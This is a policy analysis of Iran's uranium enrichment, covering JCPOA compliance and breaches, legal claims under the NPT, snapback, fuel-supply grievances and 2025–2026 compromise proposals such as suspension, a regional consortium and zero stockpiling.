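Better centrifuges could undermine all these limits, since a few can enrich as much uranium as many IR-1s, in a smaller building that is easier to hide. When Iran tested its IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, it had to pipe the enriched and depleted gas back together so that it could not withdraw either. Inspectors were also to monitor centrifuge rotors until 2036 and uranium ore concentrate until 2041 to guard against secret plants.

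### From compliance to 60%

Iran kept within the limits on stockpile and enrichment level for almost three and a half years. From January 2016 to mid-2019, the IAEA told the Security Council 15 times that Iran was implementing its commitments (United Nations, 2019). The IAEA issued its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) on 31 May 2019, more than a year after Trump had left the deal. Iran then held 174.1 kg of low-enriched uranium, below the limit of 202.8 kg, and had enriched none above the permitted level, according to Metzler's *UN atomic watchdog raises questions of Iran’s centrifuge use*. Inspectors had reached every place they needed to visit under the Additional Protocol, according to a paragraph quoted in Arms Control Law's *May 31, 2019 IAEA Director General’s Report on Verification of UNSCR 2231* (2019).

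DW's *Iran still complying with nuclear deal, says IAEA* (2019) reported that the agency had raised a concern about the advanced IR-6 centrifuges Iran had installed.

Iran complied for a year after the American withdrawal, which is good evidence that it could accept the limits, though it may also have been waiting to see whether the other parties could still deliver the promised trade. The IAEA (2019) told its board that Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced on 8 May 2019 that it would stop some of its measures under the deal. In *IAEA* (2019), Iran's state news agency, IRNA, quotes the council as invoking paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal.

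Paragraph 26 records Iran's statement that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 allowed a party to stop performing its commitments if a serious complaint remained unresolved after a dispute procedure of about five weeks. The text therefore gave Iran a basis for what it did, but a weaker one than Iran claimed, because paragraph 26 does not commit the other governments to Iran's view.

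The first limit Iran exceeded was the one on its stockpile. The IAEA measured the stockpile on 1 July and reported the result the same day in its *July 2019 Board Report* (2019). Detection worked as Einhorn had hoped, but Washington had already reimposed the sanctions meant to deter a breach and had little left to threaten short of force.

For the next year and a half Iran enriched far more uranium but raised the enrichment level only slightly. In May 2020 it held 1,571.6 kg, nearly eight times the limit, none of it enriched above 4.5%, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. The American representative at the IAEA condemned Iran's actions as "transparent attempts at extortion". This implies that Iran was breaking the limits to gain something from other governments, which is a different aim from rushing to build a bomb.

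Iran took the more dangerous steps in 2021, when it enriched uranium to 20% and then 60% and stopped the JCPOA's extra monitoring measures, which the IAEA (2021) listed. By November the stockpile was 2,489.7 kg, about twelve times the limit, according to Dawn's *Iran has again boosted uranium stockpile, reports IAEA* (2021). It included 113.8 kg at 20% and 17.7 kg at 60%. With further enrichment, those two batches alone would have yielded about 37 kg at 90%, more than one significant quantity.

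Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, concluded that inspectors had become less able to detect nuclear assets being diverted to undeclared sites. A year later, the IAEA reported in *Iran Enriches to 60 % at Fordow* (2022) that Iran was enriching uranium to 60% at a plant where the JCPOA had allowed no enrichment.

Supporters of a cap can fairly say that Iran observed the limits until well after the United States ended the sanctions relief it had given in return. But Iran then took less than two and a half years to accumulate enough enriched uranium for a bomb. It had kept a working plant, trained staff and thousands of stored centrifuges, so it did not have to start again.

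### Limits with an end date

The JCPOA's limits were meant to expire. In the preface, Iran looked forward to a gradual move towards a "commercial programme", and the six powers expected to gain confidence in its intentions as it did so. In his 2015 Brookings essay, Einhorn expected breakout time to fall to a few weeks sometime between years 15 and 20. Critics argued that the deal would therefore only postpone an Iranian bomb. Mark Dubowitz of FDD told Brown Political Review that the United States would have the same military options then, but that Iran would be "a much more difficult target", with an industrial programme spread over many sites.

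Einhorn replied that the growth would be slow at first. Iran had committed to follow a confidential enrichment plan up to year 14, and the limits on enrichment level and stockpile would last five years longer than the cap on centrifuges. After that he relied on deterrence, and wanted presidents to declare, with the explicit support of Congress, that they would use force if necessary. He conceded that permanent or longer limits would have been better.

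Some supporters of a cap now reject any end date. Brookings' spring 2026 commentary *Avoid any temporary deal on Iran's nukes* would let Iran enrich to a low level immediately but make the limits permanent. It argues that the NPT is permanent, that nobody can predict when Iran's government will become less hostile, and that an end date suggests Iran may one day pursue a bomb. The point about prediction is the most convincing. The NPT argument is weaker because the treaty permanently forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons but sets no ceiling on enrichment, so it offers little guidance on how long a ceiling should last.

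The Arms Control Association suggested in 2025 tying the limits to events instead of dates. Iran would keep enrichment below 5% indefinitely, unless it showed that a research reactor needed more highly enriched fuel. Its permitted stockpile and capacity could grow as the IAEA verified progress on new reactors. Iran could still loosen these limits by building reactors, but that takes years and inspectors can observe it.

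### Research on better centrifuges

Under the JCPOA, Iran could have had 400 IR-6s and 400 IR-8s by January 2026, complete except for rotors. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research institute, warned that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the deal's first limits ended. Einhorn thought Iran would still need time to make the machines work in large numbers, since ten years of small tests would leave much development unfinished. He also expected technical trouble, because Iran had struggled even with the IR-1.

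The critics have the better argument in principle. Burns's case for a cap starts from the fact that knowledge cannot be taken back, and permitted research adds to it. But Iran advanced much further after the deal broke down. By May 2025 it had installed 125 cascades, about two-thirds of them made up of advanced centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association.

The Association doubts that Iran would now go back to relying on the IR-1. It suggests limiting total enrichment capacity and letting Iran choose its own mix of centrifuges. Tehran would probably find that easier to accept, but it would give up one of the JCPOA's safeguards. Reliance on the IR-1 was a safeguard because a government building a secret plant would want a small number of efficient machines.

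### What sanctions relief paid for

The JCPOA gave Iran access to roughly $100 billion of its own oil revenue, held in restricted accounts abroad. The Obama administration estimated that Iran had already committed about half of it and faced more than $500 billion in pressing investment needs and government obligations. Einhorn expected most of the remainder to go to the economy, but he accepted that even a small fraction could matter if Iran spent it on Hezbollah or on Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria. Critics noted that nobody could recover the money once Iran had it. Einhorn proposed opposing Iran's regional activities separately, by intercepting arms shipments, strengthening its neighbours and keeping the sanctions imposed for terrorism and human rights abuses.

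FDD (2026) argued in May that Iran had used the relief to build up its armed allies, missiles and drones until Trump had to confront it. It is hard to know how much of that the relief paid for, because money is interchangeable and Iran was already supporting armed groups under sanctions.

The objection also gives little reason to prefer zero enrichment to a cap. Pompeo's 2018 terms, which included a ban on enrichment, would also have ended sanctions, so they might have brought Iran at least as much money, although they required Iran to stop supporting Hezbollah. Anyone worried mainly about how Iran spends its money has a reason to seek a wider deal or no deal, whatever the limit on enrichment.

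### A deal that one election could end

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the JCPOA "proved ephemeral", because the first Trump administration abandoned it while Iran was complying. The agreement's text gave Iran little protection against this. The United States promised its "best efforts" to sustain the deal, and the administration's promise not to reimpose sanctions was subject to the separate powers of the president and Congress. Washington did not have to seek legislation ending the sanctions until October 2023, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Until then, American compliance depended on presidential waivers, and ten months after the deal took effect, the country elected a president who opposed it.

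Davenport wants the Security Council to consider and reinforce any new agreement. Its support would give the deal wider recognition, but the Council also endorsed the JCPOA, which the United States left anyway.

The Arms Control Association explains that Tehran sees a working enrichment plant as a guarantee in case Washington withdraws from a deal again, because Iran could expand the plant to regain bargaining power. Rebuilding after full dismantlement would take much longer. A cap is therefore easier for Iran to accept than a ban, but Iran's ability to expand the plant is a risk for the United States. A ban would depend on the same American promise of sanctions relief, which a new president could break just as easily. If that happened, Iran would have the same reason to leave the deal, but would need more time to return to where it was in 2021.

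## Iran's claim to enrich on its own soil

On 8 February 2026, two days after Iran's talks with the United States resumed, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told a Tehran audience that Iran would not give up enrichment even if that meant war, because "no one has the right to dictate our behaviour", according to Oman Observer's *Iran says it will not give up enrichment* (2026). The war began twenty days later. Araghchi attributes the policy to "a desire for independence and dignity" in Middle East Eye's *Iran says right to enrich uranium is a red line in* (2026). In June 2025, Ali Khamenei had told Washington more bluntly that Iranian enrichment was "not your business", according to Tehran Times' *Leader*.

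Araghchi also said that Iran had paid "a very heavy price" for enrichment. The argument works better as a point about coercion than about past losses, which are not in themselves a reason to continue. A government that gives in after sanctions and bombing invites more of both. In December 2026 he told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson that sanctions were "a cost we have to pay to defend ourselves", according to Press TV's *War, sanctions, talks* (2026).

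Khamenei's practical argument was that without enrichment, Iran would depend on other countries for reactor fuel. He compared Iran to an oil producer that other countries bar from building refineries, and said that even 100 nuclear power plants would be useless if Iran had to ask the United States for fuel. Iran Times objected that most countries active in the nuclear field do not enrich. The comparison also overstates the danger of losing supply, because a reactor needs new fuel only every year or so and its operator can store enough for several years. But a country can build up a reserve only if someone sells it the fuel, and Iranian officials say their suppliers have repeatedly failed to deliver.

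### Broken contracts

In March 2010 Iran sent the IAEA a list of these supply failures, which the agency circulated in French as *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010). An American company had fuel ready for the Tehran research reactor in 1980, but the US government blocked both the shipment and a refund of more than $2 million. Germany stopped making fuel for the Bushehr power plant when the work was about 70% complete. It later refused to let Siemens deliver 110 tonnes of enriched uranium, despite a court order requiring the company to do so. France kept 50 tonnes of Iran's natural uranium. The letter does not mention that Iran held American embassy staff hostage throughout 1980.

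The best-known grievance concerns Eurodif, an enrichment company in France that several governments set up in 1973. In 1974 the Shah lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion to build the plant. The loan would have entitled Iran to buy 10% of the plant's output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment but never received any fuel.

The letter blames France for this, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, Iran's revolutionary government cancelled the agreement in 1979 because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power. A 1991 settlement gave Iran $1.6 billion, its loan plus interest. By then Iran wanted the uranium, but France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired. Iran still indirectly owned a tenth of the company, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that under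 the 1991 agreements Iran had "no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium". Iran's complaint of a broken contract is therefore weak, but it did learn that owning part of a foreign plant does not guarantee it fuel.

A German company began building two reactors at Bushehr in 1975, and Iran paid about $3 billion. After the revolution Iran withheld further payment and the work stopped, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. An Iraqi attack in 1984 seriously damaged the site, according to a PBS timeline (2010). Iran failed to find a company in Argentina, France, Germany or Spain to finish the plant. It also could not buy most fuel-cycle technology openly. Iran said it decided in the mid-1980s to get enrichment technology on the black market, according to an IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

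Russia took over Bushehr in 1995, and the plant began supplying electricity only in 2011. According to RFE/RL's *Factbox*, *The New York Times* reported in March 2007 that Moscow would withhold the plant's fuel unless Iran suspended enrichment, and both governments denied it. Russia delivered the first fuel that December and has supplied the plant since, which is the best evidence that Iran can rely on at least one foreign supplier.

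In his June 2025 speech, Khamenei gave the Tehran research reactor as his own example, saying that Iran had seen "firsthand how unreliable the U.S. was" as a source of 20% fuel. Argentina had supplied the reactor's previous core under a 1987 contract. When that fuel ran low in 2009, the United States and its partners offered more only through the uranium swap. Critics in Tehran feared that Iran would send its uranium away and never receive the fuel. The swap fell through, and in early 2012 Iran loaded its first domestically made fuel. Khamenei did not mention that Iran had backed away from the offer. Still, the suppliers had used a request for fuel for making medical isotopes to bargain over Iran's stockpile, which was the kind of condition he warned about.

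### What Article IV grants

Iran bases its legal claim on Article IV of the NPT, which protects the "inalienable right" of all parties "to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". The right applies "without discrimination" and "in conformity with Articles I and II". Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states such as Iran to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Araghchi said that the treaty gave all its members the right to enrich, according to Iran Watch's *Iran FM*.

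The United States denies that Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grants a right to enrich uranium, as the Arms Control Association notes. Wendy Sherman, then its chief negotiator with Iran, told a Senate committee in October 2013 that the article does not mention enrichment. American officials add that any right under Article IV is conditional, and that a government that has hidden nuclear material from inspectors cannot claim the benefits of a treaty it has violated.

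Iran and many other states, including most of the Non-Aligned Movement, reply that "production" of nuclear energy includes making fuel, and that the drafters would have listed any exception. Past American statements support this reading. In 1968 William Foster, who led the US arms control agency, told the Senate that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if it was under safeguards. At the treaty's 2010 review conference, the United States joined a consensus to respect each country's choices on peaceful nuclear energy and its fuel-cycle policies. Article IV also makes the right conditional on conformity with Articles I and II, but does not mention the safeguards in Article III, so a safeguards breach does not clearly cancel the right.

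The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A state may generally do whatever international law does not forbid, so Iran does not need a special right in order to enrich lawfully. It would need such a right to argue that other governments must accept its plants or sell it equipment, and Article IV is too general to settle whether they must. Kerry could therefore deny an "inherent right to enrich" in 2013 without showing that enrichment was illegal. European negotiators had complained of Iran's "legalistic" approach in the early talks, according to BASIC (2018), a research organisation in London. Even if Iran had won the legal argument, that would not have shown the negotiators that its programme was peaceful.

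### What snapback restored

From 2006 onwards, the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. UN members must carry out the Council's binding decisions, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter those obligations override other treaties. Even if the NPT gave Iran a right to enrich, the Council could require it to stop for a time. The JCPOA ended that requirement, so Iran's legal position now depends on whether snapback validly restored it.

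Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025 by notifying the Council that Iran was in serious breach. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the old resolutions suspended, and a Russian and Chinese attempt to delay their return by six months also failed. Six resolutions took effect again on the night of 27 September, New York time. They require Iran to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work. They also restore an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on work on missiles able to carry nuclear weapons.

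Iran, Russia and China reject this. They argue that the three Europeans broke the deal by keeping sanctions that were due to end in October 2023, and so could not enforce it against Iran. They also say that the Europeans skipped parts of the dispute procedure. In their view, Resolution 2231, which endorsed the JCPOA, expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, and Iran is no longer under any Council demand.

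The Europeans reply that they opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 and kept their sanctions because Iran was far over the limits. They have the stronger case under the text of Resolution 2231, which lets any participant in the deal start snapback by reporting what it believes is a serious breach, and does not require that participant to have kept all its own promises. Iran's fairness argument gets some support from the Europeans' refusal in 2020 to let the United States use snapback after leaving the deal, although the Europeans themselves had not left. No court has ruled on the matter.

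If snapback was valid, Iran must stop even enrichment research until the Council decides otherwise, and any permanent member can veto that decision. But the resolutions do not require Iran to give up enrichment permanently, and they do not authorise anyone to bomb its plants. If snapback was invalid, Iran may enrich as much as it likes under safeguards, as long as it does not make a weapon.

In December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that Iran should be allowed to enrich to around 3%. Iran replied that it was not his place to recognise its right or set a level, according to ABC Color's *Irán responde a Guterres que no le corresponde reconocer su derecho* (2026). Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) reported that Iran's mission in Vienna also said no binding instrument contains a 3% ceiling. The mission was right about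 the ceiling, but if the restored Security Council resolutions are binding, they permit no enrichment at all, so Guterres's proposal would allow Iran more than the Council does.

### How much enrichment Iran needs

A 1,000-megawatt reactor, about the size of the one at Bushehr, uses roughly 20 tonnes a year of uranium enriched to about 4%. Making each kilogram from natural uranium takes about 5.3 separative work units (SWU) if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, so the reactor needs a little over 100,000 SWU a year. The Arms Control Association's figures for Eurodif are similar, at 8 million SWU for almost 100 reactors, or about 80,000 SWU each.

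Enriching uranium for a first bomb takes far less work than fueling a power reactor for a year. A significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU). At that rate, a plant able to fuel one reactor could instead make enough weapons-grade uranium for 18 bombs a year. A plant one-twentieth that size would be almost useless for electricity but could make nearly one bomb's worth a year.

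The JCPOA allowed Iran a plant of about that smaller size. Its 5,060 working centrifuges would have taken about twenty years to produce one year's fuel for Bushehr, but they could do much more than the Tehran research reactor required. The 120 kg of 20% fuel in the 2009 swap represents about 4,600 SWU, and a similar amount from Argentina had lasted since the early 1990s, so the reactor needed roughly 300 SWU a year.

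Any cap based on "practical needs", a phrase from the 2013 interim agreement, could allow almost no enrichment or a very large industry, depending on which reactors count. As long as Russia fuels Bushehr, Iran now needs only a few hundred SWU a year, or none if it also buys research-reactor fuel. But in a speech published in IRNA's *In canceled speech, Araqchi voices Iran's readiness to engage with the U.S* (2025), Araghchi said that Iran intended to build at least 19 more reactors. Twenty reactors of Bushehr's size would need 2 million SWU a year, a quarter of Eurodif's output and enough for about 370 significant quantities. Khamenei said in 2014 that Iran would eventually need 190,000 SWU.

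Iran answers that it must prepare for those reactors before they open because it cannot count on buying fuel later. In April 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said Iran should be able to enrich "in accordance with its needs", according to Arab News' *Iran foreign ministry insists on right to enrich uranium, says level negotiable* (2026). But reactors take many years to build, so Iran would have time to enlarge an enrichment plant once construction was well under way. Until then, a small plant would mainly keep engineers in practice, which is as useful to a government that wants the option of a bomb as to one worried about its fuel supply.

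### Other motives

Many outsiders think Iran wants the option to build a nuclear weapon. The evidence includes its past weapons research and its stock of uranium enriched to 60%. Fortune (2025) reported in May 2025 that Iranian officials were increasingly warning that they could pursue a weapon. By June 2025, Iran had enough 60% uranium for about ten weapons but had not built one. This is only weak evidence that Iran doesn't want the option, because a government that wanted only the option would also stop at that point.

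Enrichment is also useful in bargaining. In June 2018, a month after Trump left the JCPOA, Khamenei ordered preparations for more capacity and said that Iran would not tolerate "being under sanctions while limited in the nuclear field", according to The Iran Primer. Iran has traded away high enrichment levels and large stockpiles before. But it has refused to give up its plants through years of sanctions and two wars, which suggests that they are more than bargaining chips. It may also have refused because it doubted that Washington would deliver the concessions it promised in return.

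Pride is a third explanation. Araghchi said in July 2025 that Iran could not give up enrichment "because it is an achievement of our own scientists", Dawn reported. Pride would explain why Iran reportedly asked in February 2026 for "token" enrichment that could fuel almost nothing, but it does little to explain why Iran enriched uranium to 60% inside a mountain.

These motives probably differ between officials and have changed over time. Iran's refusal to accept zero enrichment fits all of them, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. Its response to strict limits on its stockpile and advanced centrifuges would be more informative, because a small, inspected plant could satisfy national pride and the legal claim but would be a poor hedge. Iran accepted such limits in 2015, though it also insisted on continuing research into better centrifuges.

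### After Khamenei's death

The war did not much change what Iran says about its right to enrich. Before the war, Araghchi said zero enrichment "can never be accepted by us" (Iran International's *Iran says US must accept domestic enrichment for nuclear talks to succeed* (2026)), while a regional diplomat said Iran would discuss "level and purity". On 9 April 2026, after the ceasefire, the nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out any restriction (Ahram Online's *Iran rules out restrictions on enrichment programme* (2026)). Six days later, Baghaei called the right "indisputable" but the level "negotiable". Eslami runs the programme and Baghaei speaks for the ministry that negotiates, so they may have been addressing different audiences.

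Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, has spoken in similar terms. He said in a statement on 30 April that Iranians regard nuclear capabilities as among their "national assets" and will protect them as they protect the country's land, waters and airspace (Gambrell and Madhani, *Iran's supreme leader vows to protect nuclear and missile capabilities*, 2026). American intelligence agencies judge him more willing than his father to seek nuclear weapons, according to Gulf News' *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms* (2026).

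Iran's statements about weapons have changed more. For about twenty years its officials, including Araghchi in his April 2025 speech, cited Ali Khamenei's fatwa, or religious ruling, against nuclear arms. In the Carlson interview, published on 7 December 2026, Araghchi said the ruling had ended because the United States killed the man who issued it, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Irã não tem mais decreto religioso que proíba armas nucleares, afirma chanceler* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘No fatwa anymore’* (2026) put the remark in its headline. He did not announce a decision to build a bomb, and he pointed to the JCPOA as proof that diplomacy could keep the programme peaceful. Iran remains bound by the NPT, but its officials can no longer cite the fatwa as a reason to trust them with enrichment.

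It is also unclear who in Tehran may now negotiate. In the same interview, Araghchi said talks on a final deal would resume if the United States took certain steps. On the day the interview appeared, Eslami said the new leader had so far given no permission for nuclear negotiations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Ayatollah Mojtaba Khamenei gives no permission for nuclear talks*. Eslami's statement is hard to reconcile with the June memorandum, in which Iran agreed to discuss enrichment, unless he meant only the period since the memorandum collapsed.

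## Proposals between a ban and a permanent allowance

Washington and Tehran both publicly refuse to compromise on enrichment, but since 2025 negotiators have privately discussed four arrangements that would restrict enrichment without settling whether Iran has a right to it.

| Arrangement | What stops | What stays in Iran | Who controls it | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | All enrichment, for a set number of years | Whatever machines, workshops and uranium the terms leave out | Iran, under inspection | Enrichment resumes, automatically or by a new agreement |
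| Regional plant | Enrichment by Iran alone | The plant itself, if it stands in Iran | A company owned by several governments | Usually no end date, but members can leave |
| No stockpile | Any build-up of enriched uranium | Working centrifuges | Iran, under inspection | Meant to be permanent |
| Supplied fuel | All enrichment | Reactors and imported fuel | Foreign suppliers | Lasts as long as the suppliers deliver |

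Mediators were still working on a compromise in November 2026. Iran was reviewing their "concrete proposals" and sent Washington one of its own through Qatar, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*. Neither side has published the terms.

### A suspension for a term

Iran began the 2026 talks by refusing any pause. In early February, *Iran Regime Attempts Creative Negotiating Stance* (Takeyh, 2026) listed "no freeze on enrichment" among Iran's red lines. But on 26 February, an Iranian official told Al Jazeera that Tehran was proposing a freeze "for a limited period", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Iran Rejects 'Zero Uranium Enrichment' in Latest Round of Nuclear Talks*. The official still rejected a permanent halt, dismantlement and the export of Iran's uranium.

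After that, the two sides could argue about how many years a suspension would last. In Islamabad in April, the Americans asked for at least 20 years, with other restrictions, and the Iranians offered a "single digit" period, according to Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say*. On 15 May, Trump told reporters that "twenty years is enough", provided it was "a real 20 years", and complained that Iran's guarantees were too weak. *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026) reports that senior Iranian officials were willing to suspend enrichment, but not for 20 years.

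In June, CBS News described a "lockout" of 15 to 20 years during which Iran would also dismantle its nuclear sites, with financial relief paid out in stages as it complied. The Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace*, which relayed the report, added that an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards denied that Tehran had approved any text. The American official who briefed reporters on 12 June said only that the period would last several years, and the Islamabad Memorandum did not include a suspension.

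A nine-year suspension starting in 2026 would last until 2035, past two American presidential elections, and a twenty-year one would last until 2046, past five. With the longer term, Iran would have to trust more future presidents to keep sanctions off, which may be part of why it held out for a shorter one.

But the length of a pause matters less than which activities it stops. Dolzikova, in *The Nuclear Question*, asks whether Iran could keep developing and making advanced centrifuges, which it "could presumably quickly install" later. If Iran made 400 a year, the rate the JCPOA would have allowed from 2024, it would have 3,600 new machines in storage after a nine-year pause and 8,000 after a twenty-year pause, so the longer pause would leave it better equipped. If Iran had also kept its 60% uranium, 3,600 centrifuges could make a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in about two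 weeks, even if they were no better than its oldest model.

Under the 2013 interim agreement, Iran stopped making and installing additional centrifuges but kept enriching, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. If a new suspension covered enrichment, research and centrifuge production together, its length would matter again, because stored machines would age and many of the engineers who ran Natanz in 2025 would have retired by 2046.

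A deal also needs separate terms for Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium. In Islamabad the Americans wanted all of it out of the country, and the Iranians offered to dilute it under monitoring. Mojtaba Khamenei reportedly fears that sending it abroad would leave Iran more exposed to attack. In September, Harisi (2026) reported in *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* that Tehran had offered to dilute the material and transfer it to a third party, but by November Iran's security chief was again ruling out any transfer. Davenport proposes diluting it to below 5% enrichment inside Iran. Iran could then sell it, ship it to the international fuel bank in Kazakhstan, or store it above ground under constant supervision.

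A suspension is most likely to fail when it is due to end. If enrichment resumes automatically, American critics will call the end date a sunset, as they did with the JCPOA. If it resumes only with Washington's consent, Iran will have accepted a ban that Washington can extend indefinitely, which is what Iran objected to in the six powers' terms in 2006. Making resumption depend on practical need, as Davenport suggests, is a reasonable middle course, but someone would have to judge whether the need exists.

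### A shared regional plant

In a regional consortium, several governments would jointly own an enrichment plant and share its fuel. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) reports that Oman raised the idea in the 2025 talks and the United States adopted it, though *The New York Times* had earlier reported that Araghchi proposed it to Witkoff. According to Responsible Statecraft, Iran had suggested similar arrangements in 2005, when Rouhani offered to share enrichment technology with other Gulf states and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad offered foreign partners a role in enrichment in Iran.

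Axios' *Scoop* (2025) set out the terms that Witkoff sent on 31 May 2025. Iran would:

- build no new enrichment plants and stop new centrifuge research
- lower its enrichment to 3% for a period still to be negotiated
- keep its underground plants "non-operational" for an agreed time
- dismantle critical equipment for converting uranium
- apply the Additional Protocol at once

Without conversion, Iran could not have made new gas for its centrifuges, so even the permitted enrichment would have depended on gas it already held. Iran would have received sanctions relief only once the United States and the IAEA were satisfied that it had shown "real commitment."

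Accounts of the proposal differ on how the arrangement would end. Fassihi, Sanger and Swan (2025), in *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*, describe low-level enrichment as temporary. Washington would help Iran get power reactors and negotiate the shared plant, and Iran would have to stop enriching at home once it received any benefit from those promises. In the terms Axios published, the 3% limit is temporary and Iran may keep whatever capacity civilian use requires, which seems to let Iran continue enriching afterwards. Iran also had a practical reason to dislike a temporary allowance. If "any benefit" included early help with a reactor, its centrifuges would stop years before the shared plant produced fuel, and officials feared that top scientists would emigrate in the meantime.

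The proposal did not specify a site for the plant. American officials said it could not be in Iran. A senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium inside the country "may warrant consideration" but one outside was "certainly doomed to fail" (*Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). On 4 June, Ali Khamenei said that halting enrichment inside Iran was "out of the question" (Iran International, *Island vibes?*, 2025).

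John Thomson, a former British diplomat, and Geoffrey Forden, a former UN weapons analyst, had proposed an enrichment plant on Iranian soil nearly twenty years earlier. *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (Thomson and Forden, 2006) describes a plant that Iran and Western governments would own jointly and Western technicians would help run around the clock. They gave more detail in *Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*, published in The Forward. Iran would lease all its enrichment equipment to the partnership and promise to enrich nowhere else. The partnership would also lease about 50,000 centrifuges from Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands founded in 1971, and install them in batches over seven years or more.

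The Urenco machines would be "black boxed", as in the plant discussed for Saudi Arabia. Opaque barriers would enclose their sensitive parts, and only Urenco's own nationals could handle them. Most workers on each shift would be non-Iranian, and foreigners would hold the key management posts. Urenco already has a similar arrangement at its plant in the United States, where Americans have no access to the technology.

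Later proposals used Iran's own centrifuges. A plan described by the Arms Control Association would have put Iran's advanced centrifuges in a new multinational plant in the region, and the Rising Powers Initiative summarised a proposal to convert Natanz into a multinational plant before the JCPOA's limits expired. Because Iran already had the technology, both plans would have relied mainly on joint staffing, rather than on keeping foreign technology secret, to prevent misuse.

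A host government could seize such a plant. The one Thomson and Forden proposed had a planned capacity of five million SWU a year, enough for more than 900 significant quantities if Iran reconfigured it. They suggested mechanisms that would wreck the centrifuges, and Arms Control Wonk's *Forden and Thomson in JIR* (2006) quotes one idea, a bearing that would be destroyed if the rotor stopped. That might prevent Iran from moving the machines, but not from feeding enriched uranium back through them while they spun. Their better argument was political: Iran would have to take property from several powerful governments and reveal its intentions before it had a bomb, so a government planning a seizure would be wiser to refuse the plant.

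Nephew and Clawson (2025), in *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, give less weight to that deterrent. Nephew, a former State Department deputy special envoy for Iran, and Clawson advise Washington to judge any plant in Iran as if Iran could take it over, whoever owns it. They note that Iran might hold foreign inspectors as human shields. They also point out that secrets leak from consortia. A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's bomb programme, stole centrifuge designs from the Urenco consortium and later supplied them to Iran.

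Their rule is prudent for deciding how many centrifuges a deal should allow, but it gives too little weight to what foreign staff might notice. Thomson and Forden argued that people working beside Iranian engineers every day would make a secret plant harder to run, and ordinary inspectors don't have such contact.

The idea has become harder to carry out since 2025. Natanz is in ruins, so a shared plant would have to be built from scratch. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports that Iran struck targets in Gulf states during the 2026 war, and those neighbours would have to invest in the plant. Davenport proposes using a suspension to explore the plan, which would at least give its partners time.

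### Enrichment without a stockpile

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, described a different compromise on American television. According to CBS News' *Full Transcript*, he said that Iran had agreed to "zero accumulation, zero stockpiling, and full verification", and that this made the argument about enrichment "less relevant". He reasoned that a country that cannot keep enriched material cannot build a bomb "whether you enrich or don't enrich". He expected IAEA inspectors to have full access, perhaps with Americans joining them later, and thought Iran could deal with its existing uranium within three months.

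In such a scheme, Iran would turn the gas from its centrifuges into solid fuel as it was produced. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026) explains that uranium in finished fuel is less dangerous than gas because Iran would have to turn it back into gas before enriching it further. This conversion can be undone with time and equipment, so Albusaidi overstated the point when he called the fuel "irreversible".

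His account of the existing stock is also muddled. He said that Iran would dilute it to natural uranium and make it into fuel, but the Bushehr reactor cannot run on natural uranium. Diluting the 60% material that far would undo all the enrichment work in it, whereas diluting it to the roughly 4% that Bushehr uses would preserve about two-thirds of that work and yield some eight tonnes of uranium, less than half of what the reactor needs in a year. Araghchi later said only that Iran had offered to dilute it to "lower levels".

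Albusaidi called the offer "completely new". It was stricter than the JCPOA, which let Iran keep 300 kg of enriched gas, but Iran had already offered in March 2005 to turn all its enriched uranium into fuel rods immediately. Albusaidi was speaking as a mediator and giving his own view of what both sides had accepted, which American officials did not confirm.

Officials told the Arms Control Association that on 26 February Iran had proposed pausing enrichment for several years, then enriching to as much as 20% with a set number of advanced centrifuges. The scale of enrichment would be based on a ten-year reactor plan, and Iran would accumulate no enriched gas. Witkoff objected that 20% was more than five times the JCPOA's limit. The Association replied that he had ignored the effect of holding no stockpile, though it too found the plan over-ambitious and the limits too weak for a final deal.

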